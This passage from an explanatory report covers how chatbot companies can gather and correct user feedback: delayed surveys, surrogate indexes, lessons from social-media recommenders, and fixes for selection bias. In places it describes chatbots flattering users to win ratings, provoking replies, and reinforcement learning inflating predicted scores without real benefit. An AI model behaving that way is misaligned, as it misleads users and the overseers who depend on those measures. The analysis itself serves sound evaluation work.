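| What the company wants to know | When to ask | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Whether code or a recipe worked | A day or two later | "What happened when you tried it?", with "I haven't tried it" as an option |
| Whether the user acted on advice | Two to three weeks later | "Which of these have you done since?", listing the advice, the alternatives and "none of these" |
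| Whether the user stands by a message they sent | The next day and a month later | "Would you send the same message, a different one or none?" |
| Whether career advice was good | Three months and a year later | "Knowing what you know now, which of these two answers would you rather have had?" |
| Whether a companion fits the life the user wants | Before regular use, then every month | "Would you like to spend more time with it, less time or about the same?" |

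These delays are starting points for a company to test. Asking about a message twice distinguishes passing embarrassment from lasting regret. The career advice question shows the original answer beside a plausible alternative, in random order.

Even a late judgment is partly a forecast. Liang and colleagues prove that, in their model, the error from collecting a judgment early shrinks exponentially as the wait grows. If each week counts for γ times as much as the week before, the share of the total weight remaining after n weeks is γⁿ. For a new job with γ = 0.98, that share is 92% after four weeks and 35% after a year. After the first month, the job-seeker can extrapolate from the job itself and rely less on what the chatbot said about it. But a company that surveys after four weeks shouldn't treat the answer as final.

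### Few labels, late and noisy

These answers are difficult to train on. Luettgau and colleagues had to pay participants to get about 2,200 completed follow-ups, while Meta's team trained its heart predictor on a million examples. The answers also arrive late, by which time the company may have replaced the model they describe.

The hardest problem is that the advice is only one of many causes of what happens next. The difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found was 0.20 standard deviations. With two groups of equal size, this means the choice of chatbot explains about 1% of the variation between people. The other 99% comes from their friends, health, work and temperament, and from measurement error. If a company used each person's satisfaction as a reward for the answers they received, the reward would mostly reflect these other causes.

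Averages are much more reliable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between two versions of a model, a company needs about 400 replies for each version, and about 6,300 for a difference of 0.05. Late surveys are therefore well suited to comparing versions before a wide release, even when they are too noisy to grade single answers.

Questions about the advice itself are less noisy than questions about well-being because the answers depend less on the rest of the user's life. With enough responses to "Which of these two answers would you rather have had?", a company could train a reward model. But these judgments are open to justification and outcome bias, so the company should still compare the chatbot trained with that reward model to the old one on outcomes that users don't have to attribute to the chatbot.

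### Predicting the late answer from early signals

A company that can't wait three months can try to predict what users will say. It first collects early signals and late answers from the same people. The early signals might include a thumbs rating, edits to a draft, later corrections and a short survey after two days. It then trains a surrogate model to estimate the late answer Y from the early signals S:

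h(S) = average of Y among users with early signals S.

When the company releases a new version of the chatbot, it calculates h(S) for that version's users after a few days and compares the average with the old version's. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed this approach in *The Surrogate Index* (2019), using a job-training program in California as their example. They showed that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years.

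The method assumes that once the early signals are known, the version of the chatbot makes no further difference to the late answer. In symbols,

average of Y given S and the version = average of Y given S.

Every important effect of the new version must therefore show up in the early signals, and those signals must relate to later judgments in the same way as before. Flattery can break the second condition. Suppose that, with the old version, half of users give a thumbs up. Of those, 80% still endorse the advice three months later, compared with 40% of the rest, so 60% endorse it overall. A more flattering version raises the share of thumbs up to 70%, and the surrogate predicts that 68% will endorse the advice. But if the extra thumbs up come from users who enjoyed the flattery but weren't helped, and only 40% of them still endorse the advice three months later, the true figure remains 60%.

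The shopping experiment illustrates the same failure with measured ratings. The two chatbots had almost identical immediate ratings, so a surrogate based on those alone would have predicted almost identical hindsight ratings, but the actual hindsight ratings differed by more than a point on a five-point scale. Kirk and colleagues' results also illustrate the failure, because a surrogate that treated first-session enthusiasm as lasting would have overrated the warmest chatbots.

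Companies can get better early signals by checking the facts. For the TV, an automatic check of the chatbot's claims against the product data would have revealed the lie before the customer paid. For the job offer, a survey after a week could ask whether the user has confirmed the remote-work policy in writing. These signals still leave out slow effects, such as growing attachment, and the company may have no early way to measure those.

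The company therefore needs to keep surveying a random sample of users of every major version and compare their late answers with the surrogate's predictions. This check matters most if the company uses h(S) as a reward. If the predicted endorsement rate climbs from one version to the next while the surveyed rate stays flat, the company should retrain the surrogate on recent answers before using it as a reward again.

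## What recommender platforms found when they compared clicks with surveys

Designers of social media feeds have long had to decide whether to trust what users do or what they say. A recommender system, the software behind a feed, picks posts or videos for each user from a pool that other people have made. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, early recommenders such as Netflix's relied on star ratings, but getting people to rate everything they watched was hard, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history.

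Clicks were also a poor guide to what viewers wanted. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who wants match footage but clicks on one video after another of people talking about the match. The company added watch time to its ranking in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time can mislead as well, because people stay up late watching videos they would rather have skipped. YouTube therefore asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave the video four or five stars.

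### Two kinds of survey, and controls

Companies publish little about how clicks compare with survey answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects findings from a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, as well as from public reports and leaked documents. Many of these findings come from unnamed platforms, so outsiders can't check them.

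An item-level survey is a question about one item, such as "Is this post worth your time?" A user-level survey is a question about the user's overall experience or attitudes, such as how satisfied they are with the platform or with life. A user control is a button or setting that changes what the user sees in future, such as "Not interested" or "Block this user".

A platform usually shows surveys to a small random sample of users, whereas controls collect feedback only from people who choose to use them. At most platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of users did so, not counting those who only followed accounts. When *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) asked 300 US adults about YouTube's "Not interested" button, 44% didn't know it existed. Default settings also strongly affect how many people use a control. An internal Meta document from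 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure shows how many people wanted their like counts hidden.

### Predicting answers from users nobody asked

Five of the seven platforms were already using item-level surveys to train models that predict how other users would answer. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the process for Facebook's short videos:

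1. Meta shows randomly chosen users a question after a video: "To what extent does this video match your interests?"
2. It reduces their answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, to yes or no, and weights them to correct for differences in who responds.
3. It trains a small model to predict a yes. The inputs include what the main ranking system has already predicted about that user and video, such as the chance of a like.
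4. It runs the small model on other videos the user might see, and moves them up or down the feed.

The third step makes a few thousand answers a day more useful, because the main system has already learned from a vast number of actions and the small model only has to learn how the main system's predictions relate to interest. Meta had previously inferred interest with simple rules. When those rules identified a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. More than a third of the new model's positive predictions were still wrong.

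Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, give the mathematics of a similar model at Meta, trained on a question about whether the user would return for more posts like the one they had just seen. For a user and video with features x, the predicted chance of a positive answer is

p = σ(w·x + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The final ranking score is

base score + α, if p > 0.76

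base score − β(0.38 − p), if p < 0.38

base score, otherwise.

The constants α and β control how much the survey matters. A video with p = 0.8 gains α, one with p = 0.2 loses 0.18β, and one with p = 0.5 does not change. The team set the upper threshold so that about 80% of predictions above it would be correct, and did not adjust videos whose predictions were uncertain.

Predictions like these can be useful even when they are weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predictions and users' answers was typically around 0.2, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in answers. But a feed chooses from many items, and if predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, showing only the top tenth by predicted answer raises the average answer by 0.35 standard deviations compared with a random choice.

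Leaked Facebook documents give some idea of the practical effect. In a 15-day test in 2020, adding "worth your time" predictions to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. A later model predicted when users would dismiss a post, for example by clicking the X in its corner. Using it in ranking raised three survey measures:

| Survey measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Worth your time | +3.3% |
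| Helps to understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |

A model trained on users' dismissals of posts, which they made for their own reasons and not in answer to a survey, improved survey results and cut the prevalence of inflammatory viral posts by 8–10%. Rare negative feedback can therefore be valuable, although the few people who give it may not be typical.

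### How wording changes the answer

Workshop participants had often found that users gave quite different answers when asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger other people. Users also answered quite differently when asked whether they liked a post and whether it was "good for the world". People may be more willing to attribute a reaction to others than to admit it themselves, but whether a post is good for the world is also a different question from whether the user likes it.

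On five-point scales, it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5. Being worth someone's time is a low bar, so an adequate video and an excellent one can get the same answer. YouTube has used the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which spread out the favorable answers. Without that spread, its rule that four or five stars means a video is valued would count almost every video as valued.

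Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions on separate samples in 18 countries. They tested how well a model could predict whether the user would come back to watch videos the next day, with and without the survey answer:

| Information added to the model | Answers collected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.0% |
| How likely the user is to return for more posts like this | 63,708 | 83.0% |
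| How well the video matched their interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Whether it was worth their time | 76,263 | 78.0% |

Only the first question made a significant difference, which isn't surprising, because it is the only one about returning. That makes it a good choice for a company that wants retention, but it may not show what users would endorse on reflection, since someone can truthfully say they will be back tomorrow for videos they wish they could give up.

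Predicting who returns is also easier than getting more people to return. When the team used predicted answers to this question in ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, or three extra sessions in every 10,000. Clicks on "Not interested" fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%, so the feed seemed to become less annoying. However, the model also used signs of negative feedback as inputs, which may explain part of those declines. Meta says that ranking by the interest question improved retention, even though answers to that question hadn't helped to predict it. Both can be true because better-matched videos can bring people back even if a single answer doesn't predict who will return.

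Companies can also choose wording to get the answer they want. According to former employees, Facebook chose the survey wording "good for the world" partly because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. The survey then helped justify demoting posts that the company already considered bad. Answers to a question chosen this way are weak independent evidence that users agree with the company.

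### Gains that take months to appear

Platforms usually test a ranking change for one or two weeks before launch. Some also keep a holdout, a random group of users who don't get the change, for months or years. In three well-known cases, the early and late results pointed in opposite directions:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to its ranking | Views fall by 20% immediately | Retention rises |
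| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is higher than in the holdout after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality terms from ranking for a group of users | Activity is up after a month, with about 0.4% more impressions | Activity is lower after two years |

The quality terms in the Facebook test were parts of the ranking formula that demoted low-quality posts. Those that demoted clickbait and ad-heavy pages made the most difference. A company that trusted a two-week test would probably have removed those terms and rejected YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos.

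A sensational headline gets clicks immediately, but users learn that the feed isn't worth opening only after many disappointments. The two-selves model similarly predicts that more tempting content lengthens visits until users start to stay away. Three cases don't show how often this happens, though, and people are more likely to retell tests that reversed dramatically than those in which the early result held up.

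Newer reports of success need the same caution. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), a short-video platform trained its ranking on questionnaire answers, and both satisfaction and watch time rose in an A/B test, but the test lasted only seven days. In Meta's test of its interest model on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. But Meta had trained the model on the same survey question, so the ratings were bound to look better than an independent measure would.

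### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter (now X) without the company's help. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users to install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter and answered questions about its politics and emotions.

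The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. If engagement were a good guide to what people say they want, the algorithm's choices should easily beat whatever happened to be most recent. Milli and colleagues found these differences between the two sets, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with recent tweets |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
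| User wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

Overall, users barely preferred the algorithm's choices, and on politics they preferred the recent tweets. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Comparing the algorithm's choices with tweets from accounts users already followed also rules out the explanation that users see angry tweets only because they follow angry people.

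The team then used the answers to build a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten highest out of about 20, breaking ties at random. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's timeline, but they were less partisan mainly because fewer came from the other political side. The new timeline also contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may therefore create echo chambers.

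When the researchers made a small change, breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the timeline contained much less hostility and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side. A three-point scale produces many ties, so a designer can often pursue another goal without overruling anyone's stated preference. Milli has also worked on a method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want.

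The audit has several limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the re-ranked timeline drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked. Participants answered seconds after reading each tweet, so their stated preferences were not necessarily considered ones. They may also have answered in ways that made them look better, which is one reason economists have traditionally trusted behavior more than words.

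Later studies found similar gaps. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds. They said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement did not reflect this preference. The feeds they put together had less in common with the engagement-maximizing feed than randomly ordered feeds did.

The type of engagement matters as well. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, and compared them with the values that 715 US users of X said they held. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values that the feed's ranking promoted. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well:

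| Action | Correlation with Democrats' values | Correlation with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users who argue with posts they dislike are shown more of them. They haven't tested this directly, and the figures for individual actions come from only 149 people. The idea fits the BlenderBot experiment, in which selecting for any reply made the chatbot more provocative.

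### The evidence in favor of engagement

Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that feeds ranked by predicted engagement consistently lead to much higher long-run retention than chronological feeds. When Facebook and Instagram switched some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

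These experiments compare a chronological feed with one ranked by the platform's full formula, including its quality terms. In the 2020 test, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The results therefore show that users return more often to a ranked feed than to a chronological one, but not that ranking by engagement alone is best. Platforms at the workshop generally believed that adding quality measures improved retention further.

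A stronger reason for doubt is that better ranking rarely improves people's lives by any measure the platforms have tried. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favor "meaningful social interactions". A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on well-being. Even satisfaction with the product seldom changed enough to detect.

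Ranking changes usually shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months, and detecting a difference that small takes thousands of survey replies for each version. A small average change can also hide a large effect on a few people, since a 1% change overall could be a 10% change for a tenth of users. These tests also can't capture what happens when a platform changes everyone's feed and the people who post adapt to it. Narrower questions work better. Instagram, for example, found that product changes had reduced the severity of the bullying users reported experiencing.

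The largest recent field experiment found the same pattern. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 US users for up to six months around the 2024 election. Participants received either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives, such as a feed that moved compassionate posts up and insults down, or one with added news from credible sources. Averaged over the five alternatives, the results were:

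| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization (preferring one's own party's supporters to the other's) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Reported experience on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being | No significant effect |

The increase on X shows that a company can't assume its current feed already maximizes the time users spend on it. But users reported a slightly worse experience, mainly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes. A feed can apparently make people a little less hostile to their political opponents while being a little less pleasant to use. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that short survey questions inside the feeds detected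 no effects.

The fall in polarization corresponds to about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Polarization was one of ten outcomes the team had registered, and the fall is only modestly significant, though two earlier experiments found similar reductions. The extension changed feeds only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their normal feeds on their phones.

### Which lessons carry over to chatbots

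Surveying a random sample of users is the method that transfers most easily to chatbots. A chatbot company can ask users about a randomly chosen answer, then train a model on their replies to predict what everyone else would have said. Prediction will be harder in one respect, because a chatbot usually writes each answer for one person, whereas a video platform can learn from the reactions of the thousands of people who may watch the same video. The chatbot company's model has to base its prediction on the text and any available information about the user.

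The bigger difference is what happens when the predictions are wrong. A feed can show only what someone has already posted, so if the survey model overrates cheerful videos about miracle diets, the damage depends on how many such videos exist and how quickly people make more. A chatbot in training can produce whatever the survey model overrates, immediately and for every user. Predictions that correlate at 0.2 with real answers can improve the order of a feed, but reinforcement learning could raise the predicted score a lot without pleasing anyone. It would be safer to use such a model to compare chatbot versions, or to rank training examples if the selection is modest. Even in their feeds, Meta's teams gave predicted survey answers only a limited role.

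The preference for agreeable politics could also be worse in a chatbot, because it can write an agreeable answer for each user on any subject, while Milli and colleagues could only fill a timeline with friendly tweets that somebody had already written. YouTube points out that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so for news and science it also uses trained evaluators to judge accuracy, and medical doctors for health topics. A chatbot company needs a similar check on answers that users can't verify.

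Long holdouts are just as necessary for chatbots but harder to run. Facebook could switch off a few terms in a formula for some of its users, but a company that has trained a chatbot on survey predictions can't remove their influence from the weights. It would have to train and maintain a second model. An easier test is to have the chatbot write several answers and use the survey model to choose among them, as the companion app Chai did with its reward models. The company can stop using the survey model for a random group of users and compare them with the rest a year later.

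The evidence on retention transfers least well to AI assistants. People open a feed mainly to pass the time, so a platform has some reason to think that users who visit less are disappointed. But a job-seeker who got good advice from an assistant may have no reason to come back.

Controls may work better in chatbots than they did in feeds. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview, and 48% of them preferred the resulting feed to a baseline, while 29% preferred the baseline. Among those who filled in structured settings instead, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% preferred the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues doubted that many social media users would write full sentences to an assistant that adjusts their feed. Chatbot users already write full sentences, so someone with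 a job offer can ask the chatbot to argue against the offer before helping to accept it.

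## Who gives feedback and who stays silent

Every feedback channel misses some users, and collecting more feedback from the same kinds of people doesn't make up for their absence. A user's response propensity is the probability that they leave feedback in a given situation. When satisfied and dissatisfied users have different propensities, their ratings misstate how satisfied users are overall, an error called selection bias.

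Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations in a day, and 70% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users leave a rating 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4% of the time. The company gets 700 thumbs up and 1,200 thumbs down, so only 37% of its ratings are positive.

Survey researchers have a general formula for the error. If Y is satisfaction (here 1 or 0) and ρ is response propensity, then

bias ≈ Cov(ρ, Y) / average ρ.

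The covariance in the numerator is the average of ρY minus the average of ρ times the average of Y, or 0.007 − 0.019 × 0.7 = −0.0063. Dividing by 0.019 gives −0.33, so the ratings understate satisfaction by 33 percentage points.

Now suppose a new model is no more useful, but its warmer manner makes satisfied users twice as likely to leave a rating. The company gets 1,400 thumbs up and 1,200 thumbs down, and the positive share rises to 54%. If higher satisfaction had caused the increase, 82% of conversations would now satisfy the user, and thumbs down would have fallen to about 700. They haven't fallen, which suggests that users' willingness to rate has changed. A company can notice this only if it tracks thumbs up and thumbs down separately, per 1,000 conversations, not just the positive share.

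### A low response rate doesn't measure bias

If everyone in the example had the same 1.9% chance of leaving a rating, about 70% of the ratings would be positive, despite the low response rate. If both groups rated 20 times as often, at 20% and 80%, the response rate would rise to 38%, but the positive share would still be 37%.

The survey researcher Robert Groves reviewed studies of nonresponse in 2006 and found that a survey's response rate was a poor guide to its bias, which could differ greatly between questions in the same survey. For example, the Pew Research Center reports that US phone polls with low response rates overstate the share of adults who took part in a sports or recreation organization in the past year by about 16 points, but show no such bias on party or religious affiliation. Thumbs ratings could likewise be more reliable for some kinds of conversation than for others.

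### Ratings that are missing for a reason

Ratings are "missing not at random" when the chance that a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been. To test for this, researchers need ratings of things that people didn't choose to rate.

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) had users of Yahoo's music service LaunchCast rate ten randomly chosen songs, then compared these ratings with the ones the same people had given in normal use. Ratings of four or five stars were far more common in normal use. When someone rated the same song both ways, the ratings mostly agreed, so the difference came from which songs people rated rather than how they judged them.

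In a survey, 65% of users said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The table compares what they said with the estimated chance that a rating actually appeared in the data, assuming that the five opinions correspond to one to five stars:

| Opinion of the song | Users who say they rate such songs "very often" | Chance that a rating appears |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 78% | 1.4% |
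| Don't like | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love | 94% | 22.5% |

LaunchCast users said they often rated songs they hated, yet low ratings were scarce. A likely reason is that LaunchCast used ratings to decide what to play, so people seldom heard songs they hated. Chatbot ratings can also depend on both what people ask and which answers they choose to rate. Someone who finds a chatbot bad at tax questions may stop asking them and so leave no further ratings on tax answers, even if they are willing to complain.

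Product reviews tend to cluster at both extremes. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) analyzed more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, the majority of reviews were very positive, some were very negative and few were in between. Two findings suggest that this pattern partly reflects which products people choose to review, and not only how much they like what they buy. Reviews were less extreme on platforms where people review many products. In an experiment, people who had to review the last product they had used gave less extreme reviews than people who chose what to review.

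Columbia Business School reports that researchers suggest giving more weight to frequent reviewers because they are less selective. A chatbot company could try this with users who rate most answers, but such users may be unusual in other ways.

It isn't obvious in advance whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating. In data from Sharma and colleagues, Claude users gave about four thumbs up for every thumbs down. If dissatisfied users were four times as likely to leave a rating, about 94% of all conversations would have been satisfactory. If satisfied users were four times as likely, about 50% would have been.

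### How the answer changes who rates it

Selection bias doesn't always distort a reward model's ranking of answers. Suppose that, for every answer, 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. The odds that a rating is positive are then a quarter of the true odds of satisfaction. An answer that satisfies 80% of users gets 50% positive ratings, and one that satisfies 70% gets 37%. Both figures are too low, but a reward model trained on these ratings would still rank the answers correctly.

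The ranking can go wrong when an answer affects who rates it, as farewells may have done at Meta. Suppose a farewell satisfies 70% of users but makes satisfied users twice as likely as usual to leave a rating. Then 54% of its ratings are positive, and the reward model ranks it above the answer that satisfies 80%.

Users also tend to rate the final answer in a conversation. A user who gives up after the second turn may leave no rating, so ratings overrepresent conversations that reached a natural end.

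How often users leave ratings also changes over time, which can make a better model look worse. Suppose a new model raises satisfaction from 70% to 80%, but satisfied users get used to good answers and now leave a rating only 0.5% of the time. The company gets 400 thumbs up and 800 thumbs down, and its positive share falls from 37% to 33%. An A/B test doesn't solve this problem, because random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but the people who choose to rate can still differ between the groups. The trends in the Claude data are hard to interpret partly because the mix of raters may have shifted.

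A new channel can also change who uses an old one. In a hotel review study described below, inviting guests to post on the company's own website reduced the number of one-star reviews on TripAdvisor. A chatbot company that adds a survey might similarly see fewer thumbs down because users have already complained in the survey.

### Inviting a random sample

The most reliable fix is for the company to choose at random whom to ask. If it picks 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations and every user replies, the result needs no correction, but in practice many users won't reply. If 40% of the satisfied users and 60% of the dissatisfied ones do, the company gets 560 positive answers and 360 negative ones, or 61% positive. That is nine points below the true 70%, but much closer than 37%, because dissatisfied users are now only 1.5 times as likely to respond.

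Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, tested random invitations at a hotel group. All 389,789 guests in the study had already given a private rating out of ten, so their satisfaction was known even if they never posted a review. The hotel group invited a random quarter of them to post one. Karaman's estimates imply these posting rates:

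| Private rating | Posted without an invitation | Posted after an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 10 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without an invitation, the angriest guests were more than six times as likely to post as guests who gave a 7, compared with 1.6 times as likely with an invitation. Karaman also measured the difference between reviewers' private ratings and those of all guests in the study, where 0 means a perfect match. Invitations reduced this difference from 0.078 to 0.016.

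However, invited and uninvited reviews overstated the average rating equally. Delighted guests were still overrepresented among invited reviewers, as guests who gave a 10 made up 35% of those invited but 43% of those who posted. Invitations can therefore give a company a truer picture of the range of opinions without correcting the average. Only about 2% of guests answer the hotel's private survey, and the study can't show what the rest thought. Posting rates may also have been high because the invited guests had just completed a survey, and people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one.

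A company must also decide whether to sample conversations or users. Suppose 1,000 heavy users have 60 conversations each and are satisfied with 90% of them, while 10,000 light users have four each and are satisfied with 40%. Of the 100,000 conversations, 70% are satisfactory, but the average user is satisfied with only about 45% of theirs. Sampling conversations would hide how badly the chatbot serves most users.

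### Recontacting people who didn't reply

After a random invitation, the company can try harder to reach some of those who ignored it. In the example, 1,080 of the 2,000 invited users didn't reply, and 840 of them, or 78%, were satisfied. If the company recontacts a random 200 and all of them answer, it will find roughly that share. It can then combine the two groups in proportion to their size:

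(920 × 61% + 1,080 × 78%) / 2,000 ≈ 70%.

When some people still refuse, this correction assumes that they resemble those who answered on the second attempt. According to a 2013 review by the US National Academies, raising the response rate doesn't automatically reduce bias. Trying extremely hard to persuade reluctant people may even increase it, and they can answer less carefully. A short question and one reminder are probably better than repeated messages.

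### Weighting the ratings a company already has

Companies usually have far more volunteered ratings than survey answers, so they have good reason to try to correct them. The difficulty is that the ratings alone don't contain enough information. The company in the example sees 700 thumbs up, 1,200 thumbs down and 98,100 conversations without a rating. Many explanations fit these numbers equally well:

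| True satisfaction | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 1% | 4% |
| 90% | 0.78% | 12% |

Post-stratification is a standard correction that divides conversations into groups, measures satisfaction in each, and weights the groups by their true size. A company can do this by country, language or task because it usually knows these even for unrated conversations. The method assumes that within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating.

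Suppose half the conversations in the example are about coding, with 50% satisfied, and the other half are about everything else, with 90% satisfied. Coding gets 250 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down, or 20% positive. The other conversations get 450 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, or 69% positive. Weighting the two halves equally gives 45%, which is better than the unweighted 37% but still far from the actual 70%, because within each half, dissatisfied users are four times as likely to rate as satisfied users.

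Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested a more elaborate version that sorts conversations into topics automatically. They treated GPT-4's scores on a public dataset as the true quality and simulated which users would leave feedback. The raw ratings were off by 25 to 43 points. The method's estimates were off by 22 to 33 points without outside information about response rates, and by 4 to 13 points when it was given rough figures for how often satisfied users rate and how much more often dissatisfied users do.

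A company can't read the feedback rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users directly from its own feedback log, although Morandi and Viswanathan suggest it can. In the example, the log shows a thumbs up on 0.7% of all conversations and 1.7 thumbs down for each thumbs up. The correction needs the rates within each group, which are 1% for satisfied users and 4% for dissatisfied users. Calculating these from the log requires knowing how many of the silent users were satisfied.

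Inverse propensity weighting makes each rating stand for all the similar conversations without one. For N conversations, the estimate is

(1/N) × sum over conversations with a rating of Y/ρ.

Each thumbs up in the example has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and each thumbs down a weight of 1/0.04 = 25. The 700 thumbs up therefore represent 70,000 satisfactory conversations and the 1,200 thumbs down represent 30,000 unsatisfactory ones, so the estimate is 70%, which matches the true rate. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this method is correct on average if the propensities are right and none is zero. The estimate can still be noisy, because one accidental thumbs up counts as 100 satisfactory conversations.

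The weights also go out of date. If the new model makes satisfied users twice as likely to leave a rating and the company keeps the old weights, the formula gives an impossible 140%. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of N and gives a believable but wrong 82%. The company can catch this error by checking whether the weights add up to about 100,000. Here they add up to 170,000. But wrong weights can also pass this check, such as weights that assume everyone rates 1.9% of the time.

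*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) calls the problem of judging whether propensities are right in such cases unsolved. When the urge to rate depends on satisfaction, the usual solution is a small random sample. If a survey shows that 70% of users are satisfied, the company can calculate that

chance that a satisfied user rates = 36.8% × 1.9% / 70% = 1%,

where 36.8% is the positive share of ratings and 1.9% is the overall response rate. By then the company already knows the average, so the weights are useful mainly for training. A reward model could count each thumbs up four times as heavily as each thumbs down, or use different weights for farewells and other types of answer if the survey is large enough to estimate them.

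Schnabel and colleagues tested this weighting on the Yahoo song data. They estimated the propensities using about 2,700 ratings of randomly assigned songs, then trained a recommender on more than 300,000 volunteered ratings. Weighting reduced its squared error on other randomly assigned songs from 1.89 to 0.99. In a second test, with shoppers rating coats, they estimated propensities from facts about the shoppers and coats instead of a random sample. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the idea that a random sample captures reasons for rating that background facts miss.

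### Modeling why people stay silent

A selection model jointly estimates whether people rate and how satisfied they are. The best-known version, developed by the economist James Heckman in the 1970s, allows for unmeasured traits, such as a short temper, that affect both whether people rate and what rating they give. It works best when something changes how likely people are to rate without changing their satisfaction. A chatbot company could do this by showing larger thumb icons to a random group of users. If the extra ratings from that group are more positive than usual, silent users are probably happier than the people who normally rate.

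The model then has to extrapolate to users who would ignore even the larger icons, and the result depends on the mathematical form the analyst assumes. Without good data, such a model can be badly wrong, as Marlin and colleagues' work on LaunchCast ratings shows. In their model, the chance of rating a song depended on the listener's opinion of it. When they fixed those chances using 400 users' ratings of randomly chosen songs, the average error in predicting ratings of such songs fell from 1.21 stars to 0.71. When the chances could adjust during fitting, the model improved much less, apparently because it tended to assign two stars to almost every song without a rating.

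A company that can make only one of these corrections should choose random invitations, because they provide an estimate of their own and supply the information that weighting and selection models lack.

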